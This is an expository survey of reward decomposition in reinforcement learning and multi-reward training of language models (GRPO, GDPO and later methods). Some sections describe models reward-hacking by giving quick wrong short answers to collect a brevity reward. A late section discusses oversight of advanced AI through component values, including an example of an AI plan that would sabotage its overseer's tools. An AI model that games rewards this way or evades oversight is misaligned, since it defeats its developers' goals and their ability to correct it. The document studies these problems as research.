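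In some problems, averaging loses nothing. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that a language model solving problems with checkable answers can act optimally on the values of a uniformly random policy. An action's value there is the probability that random continuations from that point end in a correct answer. If the probability is above zero, a correct answer is still within reach, so a model that always picks the highest value never enters a dead end. The argument relies on all-or-nothing rewards, so it doesn't apply to the robot's choice between a certain 1.2 and a possible 2.

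Assuming a random policy causes more trouble when some moves are dangerous. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, note that acting on a random policy's values guarantees only an improvement over random behaviour, and that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge. Suppose a bridge takes five more steps to cross, and two of the four moves at each step go over the side. A random walker has at most a 1 in 32 chance of getting across, so the averaging rule gives the bridge a very low value, even though a careful agent would cross it safely every time.

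### Agents that get stuck between advisors

Laroche and colleagues also studied what local Q-learning does over many steps. Their "advisors" are learners that each handle part of a problem and report values to an aggregator. Their main finding is that the overestimate can stop an agent from ever collecting a reward.

For example, suppose the robot can wait indefinitely at the fork with separate customers, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Turning towards either customer earns 1. If the robot waits, each advisor assumes that it will turn towards that advisor's own customer on the next step, so their values for waiting add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The robot therefore waits, and because the comparison is the same at every step, it never delivers anything.

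Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. The exact condition is

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a),$$

where the left side is the best value available from a real action and the right side is the value that the advisors give to standing still. They compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but the robot's problem doesn't come from a tie. If the second delivery earned 2 instead of 1, waiting would be worth 2.7 and the better exit only 2. Breaking ties at random therefore doesn't help.

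Attractors arise easily in navigation. Suppose an agent has a wall directly to its south and one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits at the same distance and has a value of $3\gamma^2$. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, which gives $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Walking into the wall therefore has the higher value for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.

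There are two ways to rule out attractors, though an agent without them may still choose badly. The first is to work on a problem where no action is worse for any advisor than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition, because time spent on one job only delays the others, but navigation doesn't, because a step in the wrong direction has to be undone. The second is to make the agent short-sighted by lowering its discount factor. If every move is predictable and reversible and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ is enough. For an agent with four moves, this limit is 1/3, and at that value a reward ten steps away counts for about 1/59,000 as much as an immediate one.

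Laroche and colleagues also saw this problem in experiments with Pac-Boy, a maze game they built. The game has 75 possible fruit positions and two randomly moving ghosts, and the player gets a reward of 1 for each fruit and a penalty of 10 for touching a ghost. They assigned an advisor to each fruit position. With local Q-learning and $\gamma = 0.9$, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it played almost optimally, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. With the averaging rule, the player's performance was between these two, and it rarely ate every fruit.

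*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The agent trained with local Q-learning walked up to the treasure and pushed against a wall beside it until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and any chance of gold, so the gold component gave extra value to every other move. On a simulated spacecraft, local Q-learning never learned to land, while two methods that used one next action for all components landed safely and consistently.

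Local Q-learning still has the advantage that its values are simple. In another test, Laroche and colleagues calculated exact values for a five-by-five grid with five fruits and trained a neural network to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. With exact values, using the values for the total reward led to much better play than using the sum of each fruit's own best value. With the trained networks, the sum led to better play because the network learned the simpler values more accurately. The sum's advantage tended to disappear as $\gamma$ approached 1 and attractors came to dominate the agent's behavior.

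### One next action for every component

Modern decomposed critics mostly avoid this problem by using the Q-learning rule described earlier, which updates every component from the same next action $a^*$, the one with the highest total value. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which updates each component from that component's own highest-value next action, with a later method called RD², which uses the shared $a^*$. The choice of next action is the main difference between the two methods.

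The rule gives the correct values for both of the robot's forks, as long as every component breaks ties in the same way. When the customers live apart, the two exits have equal totals. If the first customer's update then assumed one exit and the second customer's update assumed the other, A would again be wrongly valued at 2.

Sarsa also gives every component the same next action, but that action is sometimes random. If the robot picks its exit at random 20% of the time, it takes the dead end in 10% of trials, and Sarsa values the shared building at 1.8 instead of 2. If it picks at random 90% of the time, the value falls to 1.1, and B looks better. Exploring less reduces the error, but then the agent seldom tries actions it rates lower and learns little about their values. With $a^*$, the values describe the policy without exploration, however much the agent explores.

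As the previous section showed, the weighted sum of these updates is ordinary Q-learning, so the total converges to the right value. Convergence is harder to establish for the components because, early in training, changes in the totals change $a^*$ and therefore the policy each component is evaluated under. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for values stored in a table, this stops mattering after a finite number of updates, and each component then converges to its true value under the best policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli, however, write of their own closely related algorithm that a component's value has no meaning until it is added to the others. That warning is fair for values read in the middle of training, but once the best action in every state stops changing, each component estimates its own expected return under a fixed policy.

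Actor-critic methods reach a similar result because the critic estimates the value of the current policy, which all components share. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore draw one next action from that policy and use it to update every component. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a separate value branch and advantage for each part of a robot's reward, then adds up the resulting policy changes.

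### What the shared action costs

Learning several values is harder than learning one, and the components' updates can interfere. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, MacGlashan and colleagues found that episodes rarely ended early, which led to large errors in the value estimates and severe conflicts between updates. Without a correction for these conflicts, the split critic did worse on Ant than every other version they tested.

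Changing the weights can also make the old component values wrong. If the robot turns towards the first customer when the exits tie, doubling the second customer's weight makes it turn towards the second instead, and the first customer's value for A falls from 1 to 0. Values that assume random actions, or each component's own best actions, don't depend on the weights, so they could be reused.

The largest drawback is that each component's value would again depend on the rest of the problem. In the fruit task, the table for each of the ten components would grow from 200 entries back to 64,000.

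Laroche and colleagues proved that the shared action leads to the best policy if every advisor sees the full state. When advisors had a limited view, each predicted the next action from what it could see, which removes the guarantee. Even so, with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent learned to play Pac-Boy almost optimally within ten passes of training, and learning converged in every experiment they ran. The method also handled noisy rewards better than local Q-learning did at $\gamma = 0.4$, even when the method's noise had 100 times the variance. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a fruit five steps away adds only about 0.01 to a value, so a little noise is enough to hide it.

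## Combining several rewards when training language models

A critic can estimate each component's value separately, but many developers now train language models without a critic. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It scores each response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt, so developers with several rewards have to decide how to use them in that comparison.

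### How GRPO scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. A program or a judge scores each response on every component, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores to get a total $r_j$ for response $j$. It then subtracts the group's mean $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

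$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

If all the totals are equal, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, the update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this calculation, meeting two goals can produce no stronger an update than meeting one. In its example, two responses each earn 0 or 1 on two equally weighted rewards. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation also doubles, to 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71.

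Different combinations of rewards can also share a total, as on the delivery robot's two days. If correctness and brevity each earn 1, a correct but long answer and a wrong but short one get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that even with continuous scores, a response's advantage depends only on its total once the other responses are fixed.

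### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' remedy, called GDPO, changes the order of the steps. It first normalises each reward $k$ within the group, then adds up the results:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \bar r_k}{s_k}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

When the second response earns both rewards, each reward now contributes −0.71 to the first response's advantage and 0.71 to the second's, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. The same calculation works when the components are the criteria of a rubric.

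In the first experiment, small Qwen models learned to call software tools. One reward checked the format of the output, and the other checked whether the model had chosen the right tools and arguments. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6 points over GRPO.

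A simpler remedy would be to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that the advantages are ±0.5 for one reward and ±1 for two. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, its accuracy was 29.3% and its output never had the correct format.

The second experiment rewarded correct answers to maths problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 29.4% correctly after training with GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of responses after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. Before training, it had answered 29.8% correctly but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time, so GDPO made its responses much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Two larger models lost accuracy on AIME with either method, though less with GDPO.

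The results for programming were mixed. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct solutions, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on the CodeContests benchmark from 63.2% to 65.8%. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, both methods passed 65.6%, but 2.5% of GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 3.9% of the other method's.

### Rare successes and rare failures count for more

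Some responses with different rewards get the same advantage under GDPO, as they do under GRPO. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are also zero after summing, because the first reward's advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second's are (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but this is true only of the separate components. The components cancel whenever two equally weighted rewards give every response the same total, because one reward then rises by as much as the other falls.

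With three rewards, responses with equal totals can get unequal advantages. Suppose that four responses score (1, 1, 0, 0) on the first reward, (0, 0, 1, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the third, so that each response has a total of one.

| Advantage from | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Second reward | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
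| Third reward | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Sum | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Responses 3 and 4 rank above the others because no other response received their rewards. Dividing by $s_k$ effectively changes each reward's weight from $w_k$ to $w_k/s_k$, and $s_k$ differs from prompt to prompt. In a group of 16 responses, a binary reward with $w_k = 1$ has an effective weight of 1.9 if half of them receive it and 4 if only one does.

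The effective weight is also 4 if all but one response earns the reward. Suppose a model gives one correct short answer, one correct long answer and two wrong short answers. GRPO gives the last three the same advantage, −0.5. GDPO gives −0.63 to the correct long answer and −0.37 to each wrong answer, so the correct long answer ranks last because it is the only long one.

Under GRPO, the correct long answer also has a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever developers add other rewards to a reward for correctness.

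### Why easy rewards take over

In Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. This happened with both methods, but correctness recovered better with GDPO.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple model of the choice between a quick guess and careful work. In the starkest case, no response can be both correct and short. A quick guess always earns the brevity reward, while careful work earns the correctness reward with probability $\rho$. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the expected total reward is 1 for a guess and $\rho$ for careful work, so guessing scores higher unless careful work always succeeds. Li and colleagues prove that if GRPO follows its average update exactly, the model ends up always guessing, even if it starts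 out mostly doing careful work. The result also covers cases where some responses earn both rewards.

Lowering the weight of brevity to $w$ lowers the expected total reward for guessing to $w$, which is still too high whenever $w > \rho$. A weight of 0.3 is low enough for problems the model solves half the time, but not for those it solves one time in five. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a weight safe for one model size failed for another.

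GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the weight. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, only the brevity reward varies within the group. With a weight of 0.1, each answer's total reward is either 0 or 0.1, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this effect for any group in which the main reward is constant.

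GDPO applies the weights after normalising within the group, which avoids this problem. Even so, when Liu and colleagues cut the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with GDPO and 0.4 with GRPO. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

Another reason is that a hard reward rarely varies within a group. With 16 responses per prompt, a reward that the model earns 1% of the time varies in only about 15% of groups, while one that it earns half the time varies in nearly all of them. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* that under GDPO, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies. Their method, DARA, multiplies the advantages of rarely varying rewards by the square root of the imbalance,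 up to a cap. On the tool-calling task, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. DARA's final accuracy was similar to GDPO's.

### Rewards that depend on other rewards

A more direct solution gives the easy reward only to responses that also earn the hard one. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, a wrong guess earns nothing, so careful work is better whenever it has any chance of success. Liu and colleagues tested such a conditional reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and got these results on AIME.

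| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination made the model more accurate than it was before training. The condition had a larger effect on accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO, but more responses exceeded the limit with both methods.

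Li and colleagues found a larger difference with a stricter brevity reward. When they added the rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. With the conditional reward, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. In one example, a smaller model trained on the sum was asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. Its eight-token response gave the wrong answer, 1, while the model trained with the conditional reward gave a short derivation and the right answer, 4.

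Their method also chooses which reward the others should depend on. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. The method selected the correctness reward in every setting they tested.

A conditional reward provides no guidance on prompts that the model never answers correctly, because every response earns zero. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, a 2026 paper on tool-using models for autonomous driving, a bonus for citing the model's memory requires a correct answer, but a wrong answer still earns a small reward if the model made at least one valid tool call. Without this small reward, the model might never learn to use the tools it needs for those prompts.

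*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weaker restriction. The secondary reward can change the size of the advantages but can't move a response that the main reward disfavours above one it favours. In the earlier example, this would keep the wrong short answers from ranking above the correct long one.

The training logs in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) also support making secondary rewards depend on correctness. Four attempts to normalise rewards separately all failed to beat a baseline that used a single combined reward with this dependence. But one of the four also used conditional rewards and learned nothing before it ran out of memory, so making rewards conditional does not guarantee success.

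### Weights that follow the training

Several methods from 2026 reduce a reward's weight once the model has mostly mastered it. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that GDPO magnifies the small differences that remain in such a reward. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41, enough to swap the order of the two best responses. SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, both taken over the whole batch. For a binary reward, this ratio is 1 at a 50% success rate and about 0.1 at 99%.

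Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same combination on turning questions into database queries. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.2% for a larger model but fell from 67.3% to 65.9% for a smaller one.

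Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress directly. They define a reward's saturation $s^{(k)}$ as its average in the current batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The new weight is

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s^{(k)})^{\gamma},$$

where the exponent $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) controls the strength of the correction. If correctness is at 0.4 and brevity at 0.95, then $\gamma = 0.75$ multiplies their weights by 0.68 and 0.11.

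They compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for correctness and brevity, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of maths problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

Training with GRPO reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, and saturation-aware weighting was the only method in the table to improve on the untrained model. Its lead over SAW is uncertain because each method had only two or three training runs, and results varied by about two points between runs. The gain over GDPO is clearer, but the responses were also much longer. The formula also treats a low score as room for improvement. If a faulty checker rejects 40% of good responses, its reward keeps a substantial weight even when the model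 can't improve on it.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only the number that GRPO divides by. The standard deviation of a sum depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards vary together, so one reward with a large range can determine it almost alone. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the standard deviation with

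$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{kl}},$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group, and rewards that don't vary are left out. Rewards that rise and fall together make the denominator larger and the update smaller, whatever their ranges.

This rescales the whole group by one number, so responses with equal totals still get equal advantages. CorrGRPO also doesn't fix Liu and colleagues' first example, since the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 whether the second response earns one reward or both. Yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. On this task, how strongly each prompt affected the update seems to have mattered more than distinguishing combinations of rewards.

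*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also corrects for correlations, but its results are a reason not to judge these methods by the rewards they collect in training. With three rewards, its method collected more training reward than GDPO in all seven runs but had lower average accuracy on new problems (0.438 versus 0.446). With four rewards, it again collected more training reward but was about 0.03 less accurate than GDPO in the two runs with accuracy scores.

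### Which words earned the reward

All the methods above give every token in a response the same advantage, however they combine the rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for GRPO with a single score at the end of the response. If one step in the middle of a solution made it succeed, the update reinforces the introduction and the filler as much as that step.

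One way to estimate how much each part of a response helps is to stop the response partway, have the model finish it several times, and count how often the answer is correct. A passage that raises this success rate gets positive credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning maths, with five stopping points per response and four continuations from each. After the same number of updates, the model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with plain GRPO. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the tokens this method used for 50 updates, plain GRPO could make 584, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, plain GRPO was 7.8 points ahead.

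Zhai and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation and treats each reward separately. Suppose a model writes a database query that uses a table called "telefone", but the table is called "phone", so the checker returns an error message. The method feeds the response through the model twice, with and without that message in the prompt, and compares the model's predictions at each token. The predictions change most at "telefone", so that token receives more of the penalty. Similarly, the tags that satisfy the format reward receive more of the credit for format.

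If $q_{k,t}$ measures how much the information for reward $k$ changes the prediction at token $t$, and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response, the method multiplies GDPO's advantage for that reward by

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

These multipliers average 1, so the method moves credit around within the response without changing the total.

Average accuracy on database queries rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the multipliers among the tokens removed the gain, which is good evidence that it came from assigning credit to the right tokens. The gain was larger on IFBench, a test of following instructions, after training with 5 to 13 rewards per prompt. The share of responses that met every instruction rose by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 3.2 for another.

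The extra passes made each training step 10% to 20% longer. On database queries, the larger model trained with this method passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps, so it still reached that accuracy in less time. The method works only if the checker's information can be written as text and changes the model's predictions. It can't divide a length reward among tokens, because length depends on every token equally.

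## Reading component values to see what an agent is pursuing

Component values can also help a person see why an agent preferred one action to another. If the delivery robot values the smooth road at 13 and the cobbled street at 7, a person can't tell from those totals whether it prefers the smooth road because of a parcel, the battery or a vase.

### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of one action from those of the other, and call the result a reward difference explanation. With weights included, the difference for component $i$ between actions $a$ and $b$ is

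$$\Delta_i(s,a,b) = w_i\left[Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,b)\right].$$

The differences add up to the gap between the two totals. For the robot at the fork, they are:

| Component | Smooth road | Cobbled street | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Charge | −14 | −8 | −6 |
| Items broken | −3 | −15 | +12 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | +6 |

The robot prefers the smooth road because it expects to break fewer items there, which outweighs the extra charge. Parcels contribute the most to both totals but don't affect the choice.

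A reward with many components would produce a long list of differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the company scored five things, and the differences in favour of one route were +5 for punctuality, +4 for breakages, +1 for noise, −6 for charge and −0.5 for tyre wear. The explanation first lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, which total 6.5. That set is punctuality and breakages, which total 9. The explanation then lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the set is necessary. Charge is enough, because neither punctuality nor breakages alone would outweigh its 6.

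### Finding faults in a design

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these displays on the simulated spacecraft. Designers often add shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Close to the landing pad, the agent should have acted mainly to avoid crashing, but the displays showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad determined almost every choice. The agent landed safely, so its score did not show this.

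MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar reliance on shaping rewards with a measure designed for continuous actions, such as the force of an engine, where there is no short list of alternatives to compare. Their influence metric estimates how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if one component were removed. It simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\lvert w_i\rvert\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert,$$

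where $\lambda$ is a step size and the gradient $\nabla_a Q_i$ measures how quickly the component's value changes as the action changes. A component with a large value has little influence if that value is nearly the same for every action, like the robot's parcels.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the metric to investigate why a two-legged robot on an obstacle course tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot expected almost no forward progress. An untrained robot falls often and rarely walks, so it learns about the penalty first. They therefore started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, robots trained this way made significantly more progress early on, although those trained with the original design also learned to walk eventually.

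Another fault was in the spacecraft's inputs. The agent's predictions for the landing reward went flat at the end of each episode, while the actual return kept rising. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so its predictions couldn't rise as the reward got closer. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving greatly improved the predictions.

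### Tests with people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its moves, and finally described how it made decisions. Each participant saw bars for the component values of each action, maps of what the agent was paying attention to, both, or neither. People who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who didn't.

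The agent also had a fault. It expected heavy penalties for harming friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values still reflected random attacks on friends that it made only during training. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. Extra information could also make predictions worse. At three of the 14 decision points, people who saw both displays made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best.

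Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants directly which of two components an agent prioritized, or whether it favored neither. The study had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some saw video clips of the agent, and others saw still images with bars showing the component values. The researchers chose the scenes either at random or with a method that picks moments where the agent's choice matters most.

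The bars improved people's accuracy in both games. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with the selected scenes and 44% with random ones. People who saw only videos were correct 26% and 18% of the time. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But the bars didn't consistently make people more confident.

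Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars, because a bar labelled "speed up" nearly answers the question. Their agents also used local Q-learning, so the bars didn't reliably predict the rewards an agent would go on to collect. They did show what determined each choice, since the agent acted on their sum.

The labels seem to matter a lot. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents on four different goals and asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal. One explanation split the agent's expected reward by time, listing the amount for each of the next 40 steps. People who used it were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that gain came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. People who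 saw videos of the agent in similar situations were right 53.0% of the time. People were often overconfident whichever explanation they saw.

### Changing the weights while the agent runs

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed using component values to oversee and control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The proposal assumes a system that assigns a value to each thought or plan it considers. If the system predicts each reward component separately, an overseer can see which reward it expects a plan to bring, even if the path to that reward is long. A single value would show only that the system rates the plan highly. For example, the overseer could see whether the system values a plan because it helps with yesterday's command, last week's command or both.

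The system would add up the components to compare plans and would still train its policy on the total, so its behaviour would not change. Byrnes estimates that this would take a few percent more computation, since 20 outputs add little to a large network. Training a separate policy for each component would take several times as much computation.

Separate values also let designers change the agent's behavior faster. If designers change a single combined reward, the old values persist until the agent relearns them, and in simple algorithms the correction may move back only one step per episode. Byrnes compares this to a car whose wheels respond slowly to the steering wheel. With separate values, designers can change a weight and affect the agent's next comparison. If they cut the breakage penalty from 30 to 10, the robot would switch to the cobbled street that same morning.

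The new totals still describe the old policy. If they are accurate, an agent that always picks the action with the highest total will do at least as well under the new weights as the old policy would, but it may need more training to match the best policy.

Habits would also take longer to change. Byrnes gives the example of a person who suddenly stops caring about others' admiration. They would still think of telling a joke, but the idea would no longer appeal once they considered it. The method therefore works only when the agent checks its values before acting. Byrnes argues that a dangerous new plan would almost certainly involve such a check. Language models trained with GRPO have no value function, so an overseer would have nothing to read or reweight.

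An overseer also couldn't always tell a harmful plan from a harmless one, because the vector shows which reward a plan serves but not how the plan would obtain it. Byrnes gives the example of a thought that might be part of a plan to sabotage the overseer's tools or might be a harmless improvement in the system's reasoning. If both would help the system complete the same command, both would score highly on the same component. Byrnes expected only a partial solution to interpretability.

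Readers pointed out existing related methods, such as successor features, which let an agent adapt quickly to a new reward by storing separate predictions. In August 2021 Byrnes added that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what the proposal describes. In his view, hunger raises the weight on eating and nausea lowers it, without the brain having to relearn what food is like. Byrnes took this as evidence that the design is practical, although the original post called parts of its account of the brain highly speculative.

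### Whether one number is enough

In the same year, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They suggested that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. They wrote that a single number can represent several objectives by combining them with weights.

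Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, reply that such an agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that does great harm while pursuing a trivial goal. They argue that designers should give the agent separate rewards for safety, law and ethics, and a function for combining them. They also object that a weighted sum of the rewards can make some good compromises impossible to find.

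Suppose the robot can make 20 deliveries a day in the north of town, 20 in the south, or 9 in each. If the weights on north and south add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so delivering only in that half of town scores at least 10. The balanced plan always scores 9, so no choice of weights makes it the highest-scoring plan, even if the company wants to serve both halves of town every day.

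A single reward can still express this goal if the company waits until evening and gives the robot a reward equal to the smaller of the day's two counts. The balanced plan then gets 9 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues note two drawbacks. The robot gets no feedback during the day, and it has to track both counts to decide what to do next. They argue that an agent that needs both counts anyway might as well learn from them directly.

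Now suppose the company cares about the smaller of the two long-run averages. Tossing a coin each morning to choose north or south makes both averages 10, so this plan scores 10, while always going north or always going south scores 0. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of a coin toss between two plans is the average of their expected rewards. If the two plans are equally good, the coin toss can't be better than either.

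Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: any two options can be compared, even if they turn out to be equally good.
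- Transitivity: the preferences never go in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. The coin toss breaks this condition.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Consistency over time: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

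People can reasonably reject some of these. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward rules out goals that can't be compared with each other, which is how some people see justice and mercy.

However, a designer who uses a vector reward still has to choose one objective, because any fixed rule for combining the components gives each policy a single score, which the agent maximises. This holds even when the rule is to take the smaller long-run average, although that score isn't an expected sum of rewards. The objection also weakens the argument from safety. The pebble collector is dangerous because of what its reward leaves out, and a designer who thinks of a safety penalty can include it in an ordinary weighted sum.

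The remaining benefits come from keeping the components available. A person can inspect them and change the rule for combining them after training, without retraining the agent from scratch. An agent can also learn good policies for many different weights and let people choose among those policies, which helps when people can't state their priorities in advance. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this usually takes more computation. Separate components can also speed up learning, as in the earlier experiments, even if the rule never changes.

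### Missing components and wrong predictions

These benefits depend on someone naming the right components. If nobody reports breakages, the robot prefers the cobbled street by 22 to 16. The reward difference explanation would show 0 for parcels and +6 for charge, which accounts for the whole gap. That would correctly explain the robot's choice, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the robot breaks five times as many items on that street.

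The predictions for named components can also be wrong. When Juozapaitis and colleagues examined the spacecraft agent trained with local Q-learning, they found large positive values for components that could only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. The optimiser had introduced small positive errors into the value estimates early in training, and these errors grew because the agent used earlier estimates to calculate later ones.

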